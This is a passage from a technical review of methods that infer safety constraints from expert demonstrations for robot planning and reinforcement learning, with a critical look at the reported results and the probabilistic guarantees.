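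Stopping early avoids that, but the result is unsafe in a different way. The order of the bans depends on how much reward each route offered in the demonstrated task, not on how dangerous it is. If $d$ really is forbidden, a search that stops after banning $a$ leaves $d$ open, and the robot will go through it in a new task where that route earns the most. Even the ban on $a$ is only a good guess, because without any constraint a demonstrator of this kind would still choose $b$ twice in a row about 6% of the time.

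### From a list of states to a neural network

A list of forbidden states is of little use to a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a neural network $\phi(s,a)$ that gives each action in each state a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A trajectory $\tau$ then has the probability

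$$p_\phi(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z_\phi}\,e^{r(\tau)}\prod_{t}\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

Taking the gradient of the log-likelihood shows how to train the network:

$$\nabla\log p_\phi=\underbrace{\nabla\sum_t\log\phi(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{averaged over demonstrations}}-\underbrace{\nabla\sum_t\log\phi(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{averaged over runs drawn from }p_\phi}.$$

The left term raises the scores of steps that the demonstrator took, and the right term lowers the scores of steps that a reward-seeking agent would take under the current constraint. The learner needs runs from such an agent to estimate the right term, so it alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint until the policy's runs resemble the demonstrations. This takes a lot of computation, because every adjustment requires more reinforcement learning. The policy may also break the true constraint during training.

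*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* points out that the product of scores can be too strict, but also too lenient about states where the network is unsure. For example, 100 steps with a score of 0.99 each give a product of only 0.37. A single score of 0.5, however, only halves a trajectory's probability, and an extra reward of $\log 2\approx0.69$ cancels that out. If a shortcut through one such state earns 2 more reward than the demonstrated route, the model makes the shortcut $e^2/2\approx3.7$ times as probable.

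### Why optimisation finds the permissive errors

Suppose 100 routes have a higher reward than the best safe route, and all 100 are forbidden. A learned constraint labels each of them correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Despite this accuracy, the probability that it wrongly permits at least one is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Whenever it does, a planner that maximizes reward will take a forbidden route.

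If the estimated constraint wrongly rules out a safe route, the planner takes another route and loses some reward. Maximising reward therefore leads the planner away from strict errors and towards permissive ones, which leave unsafe states allowed. The guaranteed-safe set avoids this problem as long as its assumptions hold, because it contains no unsafe states.

Alternating between training the policy and adjusting the constraint closes some of the gaps in it. When a policy exploits a gap, its runs look different from the demonstrations, and the next adjustment tends to close the gap. But this only works for gaps that are worth exploiting during training. On a new task, a policy may gain from exploiting other gaps, so a low violation rate on the training task is weak evidence of a low rate on other tasks.

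### A constraint shared by several tasks

Kim and colleagues treat the alternation as a game between two algorithms. Let $J(\pi,c)$ be the expected total of a constraint function $c$ over a run of $T$ steps, where each step scores between −1 and 1. One algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward subject to $J(\pi,c)\le J(\pi_E,c)$, which means that the policy must do no worse than the expert $\pi_E$ under the current constraint. The other looks through a fixed family of functions for the $c$ that best separates the expert from all the policies so far. It maximises

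$$\sum_j\big(J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big)$$

minus a term that stops $c$ from jumping around between rounds.

Their theorem assumes that the true constraint $c^*$ belongs to the family. At least one constraint from the game then produces a policy $\pi$ that earns at least as much as the expert and satisfies

$$J(\pi,c^*)\le J(\pi_E,c^*)+\bar\epsilon\,T,$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is an average error that tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

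The theorem gives no guarantee for individual states. Because $c$ can be negative, time spent well inside the safe region can offset violations. A policy that spends 100 steps in forbidden states with a score of 0.5 and 900 steps in safe states with a score of −0.1 has a total of −40, which is below a limit of 0. Even if the true constraint only counts violations, $\bar\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=1{,}000$ allow ten more violating steps per run, on average, than the expert had. Picking exactly the right constraint from those the game produced would require knowing $c^*$, so the algorithm chooses by performance on validation data.

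With a single task, the game can still lead to an overly strict constraint. Policies trained with some randomness occasionally visit every reachable state, so the constraint that best separates them from the expert forbids every state the expert did not visit. Kim and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different rewards and require one constraint to fit all of them, because a state the expert does not visit in one task may lie on the expert's route in another.

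Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a cost of 1 for each step it spent in one. Their maps divide the maze into 100 cells, of which 64 are free. The constraint learned from one task forbade 15 of the free cells, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and forbidding every cell that any of them forbade ruled out 33 free cells. The constraint learned jointly from all ten tasks matched the maze in every cell, and the policies' costs matched the experts'. In simpler tests with a single task, the method recovered a speed limit and a boundary line when the constraint was restricted to a linear function of speed or position. Kim and colleagues report total costs for these experiments, not the share of steps or runs that broke the rule.

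A second theorem covers new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the excess cost on new ones is small on average, but it could still be large on any particular task. For 1,000 candidate constraints, 95% confidence and an error of a tenth of the horizon, the inequality in the proof requires more than 2,000 training tasks. The theorem doesn't explain why ten were enough in the maze.

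Recovering the constraint exactly is harder still. Kim and colleagues' condition for this requires as many optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, so a grid of 100 cells with four moves would need 400 experts. The constraint must limit each expert, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery unrealistic and argue that a constraint only has to be right where future policies have an incentive to go. This is reasonable if future tasks resemble past ones, but a robot with an unusual new task could have an incentive to go somewhere the constraint is wrong.

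### Whether a penalty would do as well

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying constraint inference with inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that all this machinery may be unnecessary because simpler inverse reinforcement learning performs as well. Kim and colleagues' own formula for a single task shows why this is plausible. With a multiplier $\lambda$ that sets the weight of the constraint, the game is

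$$\max_{c}\,\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ and the constraint $c$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the family of constraints includes every positive multiple of its members, the learner can replace the product with a single penalty $f$. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known, and the learner no longer needs to tune $\lambda$ or solve a constrained problem in every round.

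This simplification works for one task, but the resulting penalty is sized for that task and can fail elsewhere, as the first section showed. It doesn't work for several tasks, because Kim and colleagues give each task its own multiplier, so no single $f$ can replace all the products. They note that this is why Lindner and colleagues' proof that one penalty may fail to explain two demonstrators doesn't apply to their method. The objection is therefore strongest when the learned constraint will only be used on the task it came from.

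### Counterfactual trajectories from a learned model

Alternating methods need new runs to find where the constraint is too loose, while offline methods work from fixed recordings. A leading example of an offline method is ICSDICE, from *Learning constraints from offline demonstrations via superior distribution correction estimation* (2024) by Quan, Liu and colleagues. It uses safe expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed recordings to identify behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's, which it treats as unsafe. Some of the mixed recordings may contain real violations, so collecting them may require letting a machine break the rules.

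*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* by Zhang, Chou and Chiu avoids this with Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT). Its parametric version, described earlier, recovers a few unknown numbers. The full version trains a neural network $\hat c(x,u)$ whose output is positive when it classifies the combination of state $x$ and control $u$ as unsafe. The loss has one part for the demonstrations and another for imagined alternatives to them.

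The part for the demonstrations turns the KKT conditions into penalties:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KKT}}=\mathbb E\Big[\|\nabla \hat L_t\|^2+10\max(\hat c,0)^2+0.01\,(\tilde\lambda\hat c)^2+0.1\,|\hat c|\Big].$$

The first term penalises an imbalance between the reward, the constraint and the learned dynamics at step $t$. The second penalises marking a demonstrated step as unsafe, and the third penalises a nonzero multiplier away from the boundary. The last term keeps the network from placing every demonstration far inside the safe region.

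This loss only approximates the conditions. The exact method solves for the multiplier, but this loss sets it to a fixed function of the constraint, $\tilde\lambda=100\,\sigma(\hat c)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The multiplier therefore shrinks inside the safe region but never reaches zero. The loss also drops the links between neighbouring time steps, because keeping them made training fail numerically on two of the robots. As a result, the true constraint may not minimise this loss, even when the demonstrations are optimal.

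To create the imagined alternatives, the method takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 variants by adding random noise to the controls. It estimates each variant's total reward by simulating those steps in a dynamics model fitted to the demonstrations, then adding an estimate of the reward still to come. If a variant earns more than the original controls do in the same model, the method keeps it as evidence of a violation. This applies Chou and colleagues' reasoning about trajectories that outperform a demonstration inside a learned model. Zhang and colleagues prove that a better variant must contain a violation if the expert is globally optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. They don't expect these assumptions to hold exactly, but in a check against the true constraints on five simulated robots, 92% to 100% of the kept variants contained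 at least one violation.

For the variants that the method keeps, the loss then raises the *average* of $\hat c$ over the steps:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CF}}=\text{mean over variants of }\ \max\Big(m-\frac1H\sum_{h}\hat c(x_h,u_h),\,0\Big)^2,$$

with $H=24$ steps and a positive margin $m$. The proof only shows that at least one step is unsafe. If 23 of the 24 steps are safe, the average under the true constraint could be negative, and the loss would then push the network away from the truth. In the tests, between 75% and 100% of the steps in these variants were unsafe, so the average worked reasonably well.

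An ablation experiment shows why the method needs both parts. The table gives the share of recorded transitions (single steps from one state to the next) that each version of the method permits in the mixed dataset.

| Task and constraint | Truly safe | KKT part only | Counterfactuals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| BlockedAnt, joint speeds | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
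| BlockedHopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The KKT part alone is too permissive on four of the five tasks because it uses no data from outside the demonstrations. The counterfactuals alone make the network forbid everything. With both, the learned constraint permits somewhat less than the true one on every task, which might suggest that the permitted region lies inside the safe one.

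It doesn't, at least not on three of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues also report the probability that the network gives a random unsafe transition a higher score than a random safe one. For Ant, if every permitted transition were safe, the permitted ones would make up 68/77, or 88%, of all the safe ones, and every one of them would score below every unsafe transition. The probability would then be at least 0.88, but it is 0.83. For BlockedAnt it would be at least 0.84 and is 0.62, and for Walker it would be at least 0.78 and is 0.71. The network therefore permits some unsafe transitions on these tasks while forbidding safe ones. (The scores come from held-out transitions, so small differences between samples could matter for Ant, but hardly for BlockedAnt.)

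### How CF-KKT compares with ICSDICE

Zhang and colleagues trained policies under the learned constraints and counted how many steps in 1,000-step episodes violated the true constraints. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Task | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| BlockedAnt | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| BlockedHopper | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | 170.1 | 74.3 |

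CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task, even though its constraint learner used 50,000 transitions and ICSDICE used 250,000. The number of violations varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 56 on Walker. In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT's plans were in forbidden areas 4% to 9% of the time, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Some of that time was due to the controller cutting across corners, since even a planner with the true map was in forbidden areas up to 6% of the time.

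The robot experiments don't show that the whole process works without unsafe data. CF-KKT learned the constraint from safe demonstrations, but the policy then also trained on the mixed dataset, after a filter removed the transitions that the constraint marked as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues did this to match how others had tested ICSDICE. Training on recordings may also make the constraint look safer than it is, because the policy has fewer chances to find gaps in the constraint than one that explores freely.

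The method is also sensitive to errors in the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, violations rose from 54 to 134 per episode on HalfCheetah and from 15 to 89 on BlockedAnt. The KKT conditions depend on the reward's gradient, and a network can predict values well while getting the gradient wrong. Training the network on the true gradient as well reduced violations to 51 and 67, but the true gradient isn't available when the reward is unknown.

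Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of errors in the dynamics for the parametric constraint, but not for the neural one. Under certain regularity conditions, a small change in the weights of the dynamics network causes at most a proportionally small change in the recovered parameter. The bound compares nearby networks with each other and doesn't measure how far any of them is from the real robot's dynamics.

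### Limiting the value of unfamiliar states

A learner can also skip the constraint and train a cautious policy directly. SafeQIL, the method proposed in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones. In familiar states, the agent learns from the task reward. In unfamiliar states, it gets a penalty of $\log\phi(s)$ instead, which grows as the state looks less familiar. The loss also discourages the agent from giving an unfamiliar state a higher estimated value than a similar demonstrated state. This addresses the problem of uncertain states with high rewards, because a large reward no longer makes an unfamiliar state look attractive. (The printed formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the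 least similar one; presumably it should be the highest.)

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested their method, SafeQIL, on four simulated tasks with 40 human demonstrations per task, none of which broke a rule. The table shows the average safety cost per episode. "Unconstrained" is SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. ICRL is Malik and colleagues' approach with two sets of training parameters, and VICRL is a variant that infers a distribution over constraints. The imitation method learns a reward from the demonstrations with a classifier.

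| Task | Unconstrained | ICRL | VICRL | Imitation | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 | 63 / 43 | 63 | 45 | 34 |
| Circle within a boundary | 392 | 178 / 34 | 5 | 34 | 29 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 222 / 146 | 35 | 98 | 70 |
| Push an object | 245 | 203 / 179 | 56 | 88 | 57 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, but its cost stayed far above the demonstrators' cost of zero. It also earned less than half the human reward on the goal task and slightly negative rewards on the button and pushing tasks. VICRL's lower cost on the button task came from a policy that failed the task completely. On the goal task, ICRL with its first set of parameters did no better than the unconstrained algorithm it builds on, which had a cost of 61, so the learned constraint had no useful effect.

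In an ablation on the goal task, the average cost without the limit on unfamiliar states was 29 instead of 34, though it varied much more between runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros present the limit as a way to make safety more consistent, and these results support no more than that. They also acknowledge that the classifier can be badly calibrated far from the demonstrations, making the policy too strict or too loose there.

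These results are also relevant to Hugessen and colleagues' objection. The imitation method, which is close to plain inverse reinforcement learning, had a lower cost than ICRL in seven of the eight comparisons. However, it also used a different underlying algorithm, SAC, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of inferring a constraint.

### Rules about the order of events

All the methods so far evaluate each step separately. Some rules concern the order of events, such as staying away from a blue area until the robot has reached a green one. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) write such rules in temporal logic, which combines conditions like "distance to blue is above 0.25" with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". A genetic algorithm builds formulas by combining and mutating earlier ones. It favours short formulas that every demonstration satisfies and that earlier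 policies break. The learner then trains a new policy under the best formula and repeats the process, much as in Kim and colleagues' game.

ILCL had the lowest violation rates of the methods that Cho and colleagues compared, but its rates could still be high. When they transferred the learned rule for inserting a peg into a shallow hole to holes at new angles, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule. A run counted as a violation if it broke the true rule at even one step, and most violations were small. They occurred partly because the training algorithm enforces the learned rule only approximately.

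To separate errors in the learned rule from errors in following it, Cho and colleagues took one example learned rule from each task and examined 1,000 runs that obeyed it completely. They counted how many of these runs broke the true rule.

| Task | Runs that broke the true rule |
|---|---|
| Wiping a surface with steady pressure | 0% |
| Avoiding red, and avoiding blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
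| Inserting a peg while keeping contact | 11.2% |
| Visiting red, green and blue in order | 18.5% |

The gap in ILCL's version of the rule about red, blue and green is small. ILCL keeps the agent slightly further from red and blue than necessary, at 0.205 instead of 0.2 and 0.267 instead of 0.25. But it counts green as reached at a distance of 0.081 instead of 0.08, so an agent can turn towards blue slightly too early. This could explain the violations in this task, which were tiny. The violations in the task of visiting three regions were much larger, so a slightly wrong distance probably doesn't explain them.

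## Constraint estimates with a stated confidence level

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that the guaranteed-safe set can be tiny or disconnected, which leaves a planner without a route. In a cluttered home, for example, a robot arm is unlikely to have a guaranteed-safe route unless the demonstrations came up against each obstacle around it.

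Several methods therefore relax the requirement by treating some constraints as more probable than others and accepting a plan that is safe with probability at least $p$. This gives the planner more routes to choose from, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

### A belief over the consistent constraints

Chou and colleagues start from a prior $p(\theta)$, which gives each value of the constraint's parameters a probability before the learner sees any demonstrations. As before, $F$ is the set of values under which every demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions. After the demonstrations, the learner's belief is

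$$b(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)}{\int_F p(\theta')\,d\theta'}\ \text{ if }\theta\in F,\qquad b(\theta)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The demonstrations eliminate some values, and the learner scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Any two remaining values keep the probability ratio they had in the prior.

This formula requires all of $F$, whereas answering a query about a single state only required checking whether a solution existed. The learner builds $F$ from boxes, starting with the largest box of parameter values that all fit. Suppose a demonstration on the line shows only that the limit is at least 6, and the largest candidate is 10. An interval with centre $c$ and half-width $s$ fits if $c-s\ge6$ and $c+s\le10$, so the largest has $c=8$ and $s=2$. With more parameters, the learner likewise requires each condition to hold in its worst case over the box, and maximises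 the product of the half-widths. It then removes that box and repeats the search until nothing is left. When the obstacles are unions of boxes, $F$ is too, so the search finds all of $F$ in finitely many rounds.

### Choosing between two routes

Suppose the demonstrations leave three possible positions for an obstacle, and a robot can take a 10-metre route or a 14-metre one.

| Candidate | Belief | Short route | Long route |
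|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Free | Free |
| B | 0.3 | Blocked | Free |
| C | 0.2 | Free | Blocked |

Neither route is safe under all three candidates, so no plan is guaranteed to be safe. The short route is safe with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the long route with probability 0.8. If the required confidence level is 75%, the robot takes the long route.

If the robot has a bump sensor and hits something on the long route, only candidate C remains, so it can turn back and take the short route, which must be clear. With the sensor, starting with the long route leads to 0.2 violations on average, and starting with the short route leads to 0.3.

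The order changes if distance matters more than bumps. Suppose each obstacle is halfway along its route. Starting with the short route means travelling 10 metres with probability 0.7 and 5 + 5 + 14 = 24 metres with probability 0.3, an average of 14.2 metres. Starting with the long route means travelling 16 metres on average.

Chou and colleagues offer one policy for keeping violations low and another for keeping costs low. Under the first, the robot follows the plan most likely to be safe. Under the second, it follows the plan with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of being safe. Here that ratio is 14.3 for the short route and 17.5 for the long one. Both policies consider one plan at a time, so they only approximate the best sequence of decisions.

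With infinitely many candidates, the probability that a plan is safe is an integral over all the values of $\theta$ that permit it. Computing this exactly while also searching for the plan is too hard. The program instead chooses a trajectory together with a few non-overlapping boxes $B_i$ inside $F$, and requires the trajectory to be safe for every $\theta$ in those boxes. If the prior is uniform, the condition on the probability becomes

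$$\sum_i \text{Vol}(B_i)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{Vol}(F),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the risk that the user accepts. The plan may also be safe for some values outside the boxes, so under the belief its probability of being safe is at least $1-\varepsilon$. For complex dynamics or constraints, the planner usually has to work with a finite sample of constraints from the belief, and then this bound no longer applies.

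As the robot moves, its sensor readings eliminate more candidates. Some readings are ambiguous. For instance, an arm can detect from its joint torques that it has hit something, but not which part made contact. The learner then requires at least one of the possible contact points to be unsafe, just as it does with the states of a trajectory with a lower objective value.

### Three tests of the belief-based planner

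In each test, Chou and colleagues compared their planner with an optimistic planner and a second alternative, which varied by test. Where a test had several runs, the figures are averages.

| Test | Measure | Belief-based | Alternative | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a load | Violations | 0.54 | 1.30 | 9.10 |
| Robot arm at a shelf | Distance moved by the joints, in radians | 8.19 | 18.24 | 143.31 |
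| Quadrotor in a maze | Control cost | 1.28 | 6.29 | 5.51 |

In the first test, no plan could reach the goal in time while satisfying every consistent constraint. The alternative method kept sampling constraints and enforcing all of them until it could no longer find a plan. The optimistic planner avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe set and had 9.10 violations, so that fallback can be risky.

In the maze, a guaranteed-safe route existed, but its path cost was about five times that of the belief-based planner's routes. The quadrotor could see obstacles up to two metres away and avoided states from which a crash would be inevitable, so when it guessed wrong, it changed course without hitting anything.

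The alternative in the arm test worked without demonstrations. The belief-based planner ran into a box on the lower shelf because the learner had assumed a single obstacle and so had given this second one a probability of zero. After the collision, no single box was consistent with all the evidence, so $F$ was empty. The learner detected this, added a second box to its model and found a new route.

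In the two quadrotor tests, Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints uniformly from $F$, as the belief assumed. The low figures therefore show that the planner uses a correct belief well, but not how it performs when the prior is wrong.

### A constraint of unknown shape

In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) model the constraint function $g$ as a Gaussian process and no longer assume that obstacles are boxes. Under this model, the values of $g$ at any finite list of states have a joint normal distribution. Nearby states tend to have similar values, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

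The data come from the KKT conditions. For each state on a demonstration, the learner sets the multiplier of the unknown constraint to zero and checks whether the conditions can still hold. If they can't, the unknown constraint must be active at that state. In the line example, this happens at the stopping point 6, so $g(6)=0$. The test misses some contacts, such as when a path runs straight along a flat wall, because that path would be optimal even without the wall.

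The learner then sets the multiplier to 1 and solves for the slope of $g$. On the line, the cost has a slope of −8, so $-8+g'(6)=0$ and $g$ has a slope of 8. The true constraint, $x-\theta$, has a slope of 1, so the size is wrong, but the sign correctly indicates that the forbidden side is on the right. In higher dimensions, more than one direction may satisfy the equations, for example when a car brakes as it leaves an obstacle, so the learner keeps only the contact points where the direction is unique. It trains the process on the zeros and slopes at these points, with a penalty unless the demonstrated states come out safe by a chosen margin.

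For planning, the user sets an acceptable risk $\delta$. The planner grows a tree of possible trajectories from the start. Before it adds a state, it takes all $K$ states on the path from the start to the new one and computes their joint distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It adds the state only if

$$\Pr\big(g(\kappa_1)\le0,\ \dots,\ g(\kappa_K)\le0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The covariance matters because checking each state separately can be misleading. If a path has 20 states, each safe with probability 0.99, the whole path is safe with probability 0.82 when the states are independent and 0.99 when they are either all safe or all unsafe.

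Chou and colleagues tested the learned constraints on five problems. The table shows the percentage of states that the process labelled wrongly, first when it used its mean estimate of $g$, then when it labelled a state safe only if that mean was at least 2.33 standard deviations below zero. The second rule corresponds to 99% confidence that a given state is safe.

| Constraint | Best estimate: wrongly safe | Best estimate: wrongly unsafe | 99%: wrongly safe | 99%: wrongly unsafe |
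|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow cup | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 4.7 |
| Hills, car | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.042 | 66.3 |
| Two boxes, quadrotor | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.138 | 87.2 |
| Tree, quadrotor | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.000 | 37.8 |
| Obstacle, robot arm | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.003 | 73.5 |

On four of the five problems, the 99% rule wrongly forbids between 38% and 87% of the space, because the process is uncertain wherever it has no contact points nearby. Qiu, Chiu and Chou's 2025 method addresses this problem by requesting new demonstrations where the process is least certain.

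The confidence level can also be wrong. On the problem with two boxes, the 99% rule is supposed to accept only states that are safe with a probability of at least 99%, but more than 6% of the states it accepts are unsafe. This follows from the error rates. A neural network that Chou and colleagues trained for comparison wrongly labelled 10.9% of all states as safe, so at most 89.1% are safe. The 99% rule wrongly rejects 87.2% of all states, so it correctly accepts at most 2.0%, and it wrongly accepts another 0.138%.

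A single test can't show whether the method is overconfident, because errors tend to cluster. A likely cause of overconfidence is that the stated probabilities assume the true constraint is a typical sample from the process. The process favours smooth functions, but boxes have sharp edges. Chou and colleagues report that this mismatch causes ripples in the learned constraint.

They also planned 11 routes for the car and the tree problem, each required to be safe with probability 0.9, and all 11 were safe. If each route had exactly a 90% chance of being safe and the routes were independent, all 11 would be safe 31% of the time, so the result only weakly supports the stated probability.

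### Posterior probabilities from imperfect demonstrators

Both planners so far rely on demonstrations that are at least locally optimal. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, allow demonstrations that are suboptimal or incomplete, or even just isolated state-action pairs. The user supplies a prior over constraints, and the learner multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under each constraint to get a posterior distribution over constraints.

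In the previous section's example with four routes, both demonstrations went through $b$ although the route through $a$ offered more reward. Here the learner uses the same model of the demonstrator, and its prior is that each of the other three states is independently forbidden with the same probability. The table gives the posterior for two such priors.

| State | Probability of being forbidden, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
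|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 92% | 48% |
| $c$ | 64% | 14% |
| $d$ | 55% | 11% |

The two demonstrations are fairly strong evidence against $a$ and almost no evidence about $d$. A greedy search that returns one constraint would hide this difference. But the estimates also depend heavily on the prior. A planner that accepts a 15% risk would avoid all three states under one prior and go through $c$ or $d$ under the other.

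Papadimitriou and colleagues propose using the posterior to choose which demonstrations to ask for next, and to train policies that allow for the remaining uncertainty. They report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods. A follow-up, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), models a soft constraint as a penalty in the reward. The learner infers the constraint from people's rankings of groups of demonstrations, which may violate it to different degrees. According to the dissertation *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, this approach avoids computing a new policy at every step of the inference.

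### Asking for a confidence level

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that Bayesian methods usually average the posterior into a single constraint, which doesn't reflect how much data it is based on. In their method, the user chooses a confidence level $\lambda$, and the learner aims to return a constraint that, with probability $\lambda$, is at least as strict as the true one.

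The learner describes a trajectory $\tau$ by $\phi(\tau)$, the fraction of people who would judge it safe. It represents its uncertainty about this fraction with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, and then uses the cautious value $\phi^*(\tau)$ that satisfies

$$P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)=\lambda .$$

Beta distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but the second represents about ten times as much evidence. At 90% confidence, the conservative estimate is 0.77 for the first and 0.86 for the second, so more demonstrations loosen the constraint even though the mean stays the same.

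A neural network computes the two parameters from the trajectory and the demonstrations. As in other ICRL methods, the learner alternates between training this network and training a policy. The user can also set a target reward. If the policy falls short of it, the learner reports that more demonstrations are needed for this confidence level.

Subramanian and colleagues ran the method 50 times on each of seven simulated tasks. At 70% confidence, the share of trajectories that violated the true constraint fell below 30% on four of the five robot tasks. At 80% confidence, the share fell below 20% on a walking robot with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both the violations and the reward. Levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance between few violations and high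 reward.

These violation rates don't establish that the constraints have the stated confidence, although they are presented as evidence of it. If at least 70% of the learned constraints are strict enough and the policies obey them, the average violation rate can't exceed 30%. But an average below 30% doesn't show that 70% of the constraints are strict enough. All 50 could be too loose, with each policy breaking the true rule in 20% of its trajectories, and the average would be only 20%.

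A further problem is that the formula for $\phi^*$ applies to one trajectory at a time. If the errors on ten trajectories are independent, each with 90% confidence, the constraint is strict enough on all ten with a probability of only 35%. Maximising reward then leads the policy towards the errors, as explained earlier. (The paper also reverses the direction of safety in an example about driving. It describes a gap between cars that the true minimum exceeds 90% of the time, and a driver who kept to that gap would usually be too close.)

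A learner that knows the constraint exactly may still violate it by chance. For example, a robot may slip over the edge of a platform even if it knows where the edge is. Researchers call uncertainty from chance in the environment aleatoric and uncertainty from limited data epistemic. Xu and Liu model both in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. According to Liu and colleagues, the method reduces epistemic uncertainty with artificially generated trajectories and with dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network. The method returns a constraint and a policy, but Subramanian and colleagues note that it doesn't give a confidence level for the constraint.

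Zhang and colleagues point out in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that both ICRL methods still need new runs in the environment during training. Gaussian processes avoid this but become slow with large datasets and require known dynamics. Zhang and colleagues' own 2026 method avoids all three problems, but it returns a single neural network with no stated probability of being safe.

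### When the stated probability is wrong

The example of the quadrotor with a load shows how much a probability can depend on the prior. Its one demonstration reached a squared control effort of 97.85 without touching the limit, so the limit had to be higher, but the demonstration gave no upper bound. The learner treated values up to 100 as uncertain, and that figure must have come from the range of limits covered by the prior.

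Consider a new plan that needs a control effort of 99. With a uniform prior, the probability that this is within the limit is

$$\frac{100-99}{100-97.85}=0.47 .$$

If someone had set the top of the range at 200, it would be

$$\frac{200-99}{200-97.85}=0.99 .$$

Suppose the true limit is 98. With the wider range, the belief assigns only about 1% probability to limits below 99, so a planner that requires 95% confidence accepts the plan. The quadrotor then exceeds its limit every time it flies that way. The guaranteed-safe set ends at 97.85 in both cases, because it depends on which limits are possible, not on how probable they are.

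More demonstrations correct such a prior only if they rule out some of the wrong values. If every new flight also stays below 97.85 without touching the limit, the belief does not change. A torque sensor would reveal the mistake, but only after the quadrotor had exceeded the limit.

The model of the demonstrator can also cause errors. In their belief-based planner, Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration is equally probable under every constraint for which it is locally optimal. For example, an obstacle may be equally likely to block the right side or to leave both sides open, in which case demonstrators choose a side at random. The probability that five demonstrators all go left is 1 if the right side is blocked and 1/32 if both sides are open. If all five do go left, Bayes' rule gives a 97% probability that the right side is blocked. Chou and colleagues' formula leaves this probability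 at 50%, since going left is locally optimal in both cases. A planner that uses the formula would therefore assign the route on the right a 50% chance of being safe, when the true figure is 3%.

One could guard against a bad prior by trying several and accepting only plans that are probably safe under all of them. This helps as long as the priors are reasonably similar. Requiring a plan to pass under every possible prior would bring back the original problem, because one of those priors puts all its weight on the strictest constraint for that plan. Only a plan that is safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations would pass.

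## How the coverage of the demonstrations limits what can be certified

A learner cannot infer some parts of a constraint, no matter how many demonstrations it receives. In 2018, Chou and colleagues proved that a learner that knows nothing about an obstacle's shape cannot certify the middle of a large obstacle as unsafe, even after infinitely many perfect demonstrations. Demonstrations give no evidence of other constraints, because no task gives the demonstrator a reason to violate them.

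### Why certificates stop near the boundary

Suppose a robot moves in discrete steps, none longer than $\Delta x$. According to the learnability theorem, every state that the learner can certify as unsafe lies within $\Delta x$ of the obstacle's boundary $\partial A$:

$$G_{\neg s}\subseteq\{x\in A:\ \text{distance from }x\text{ to }\partial A\le\Delta x\}.$$

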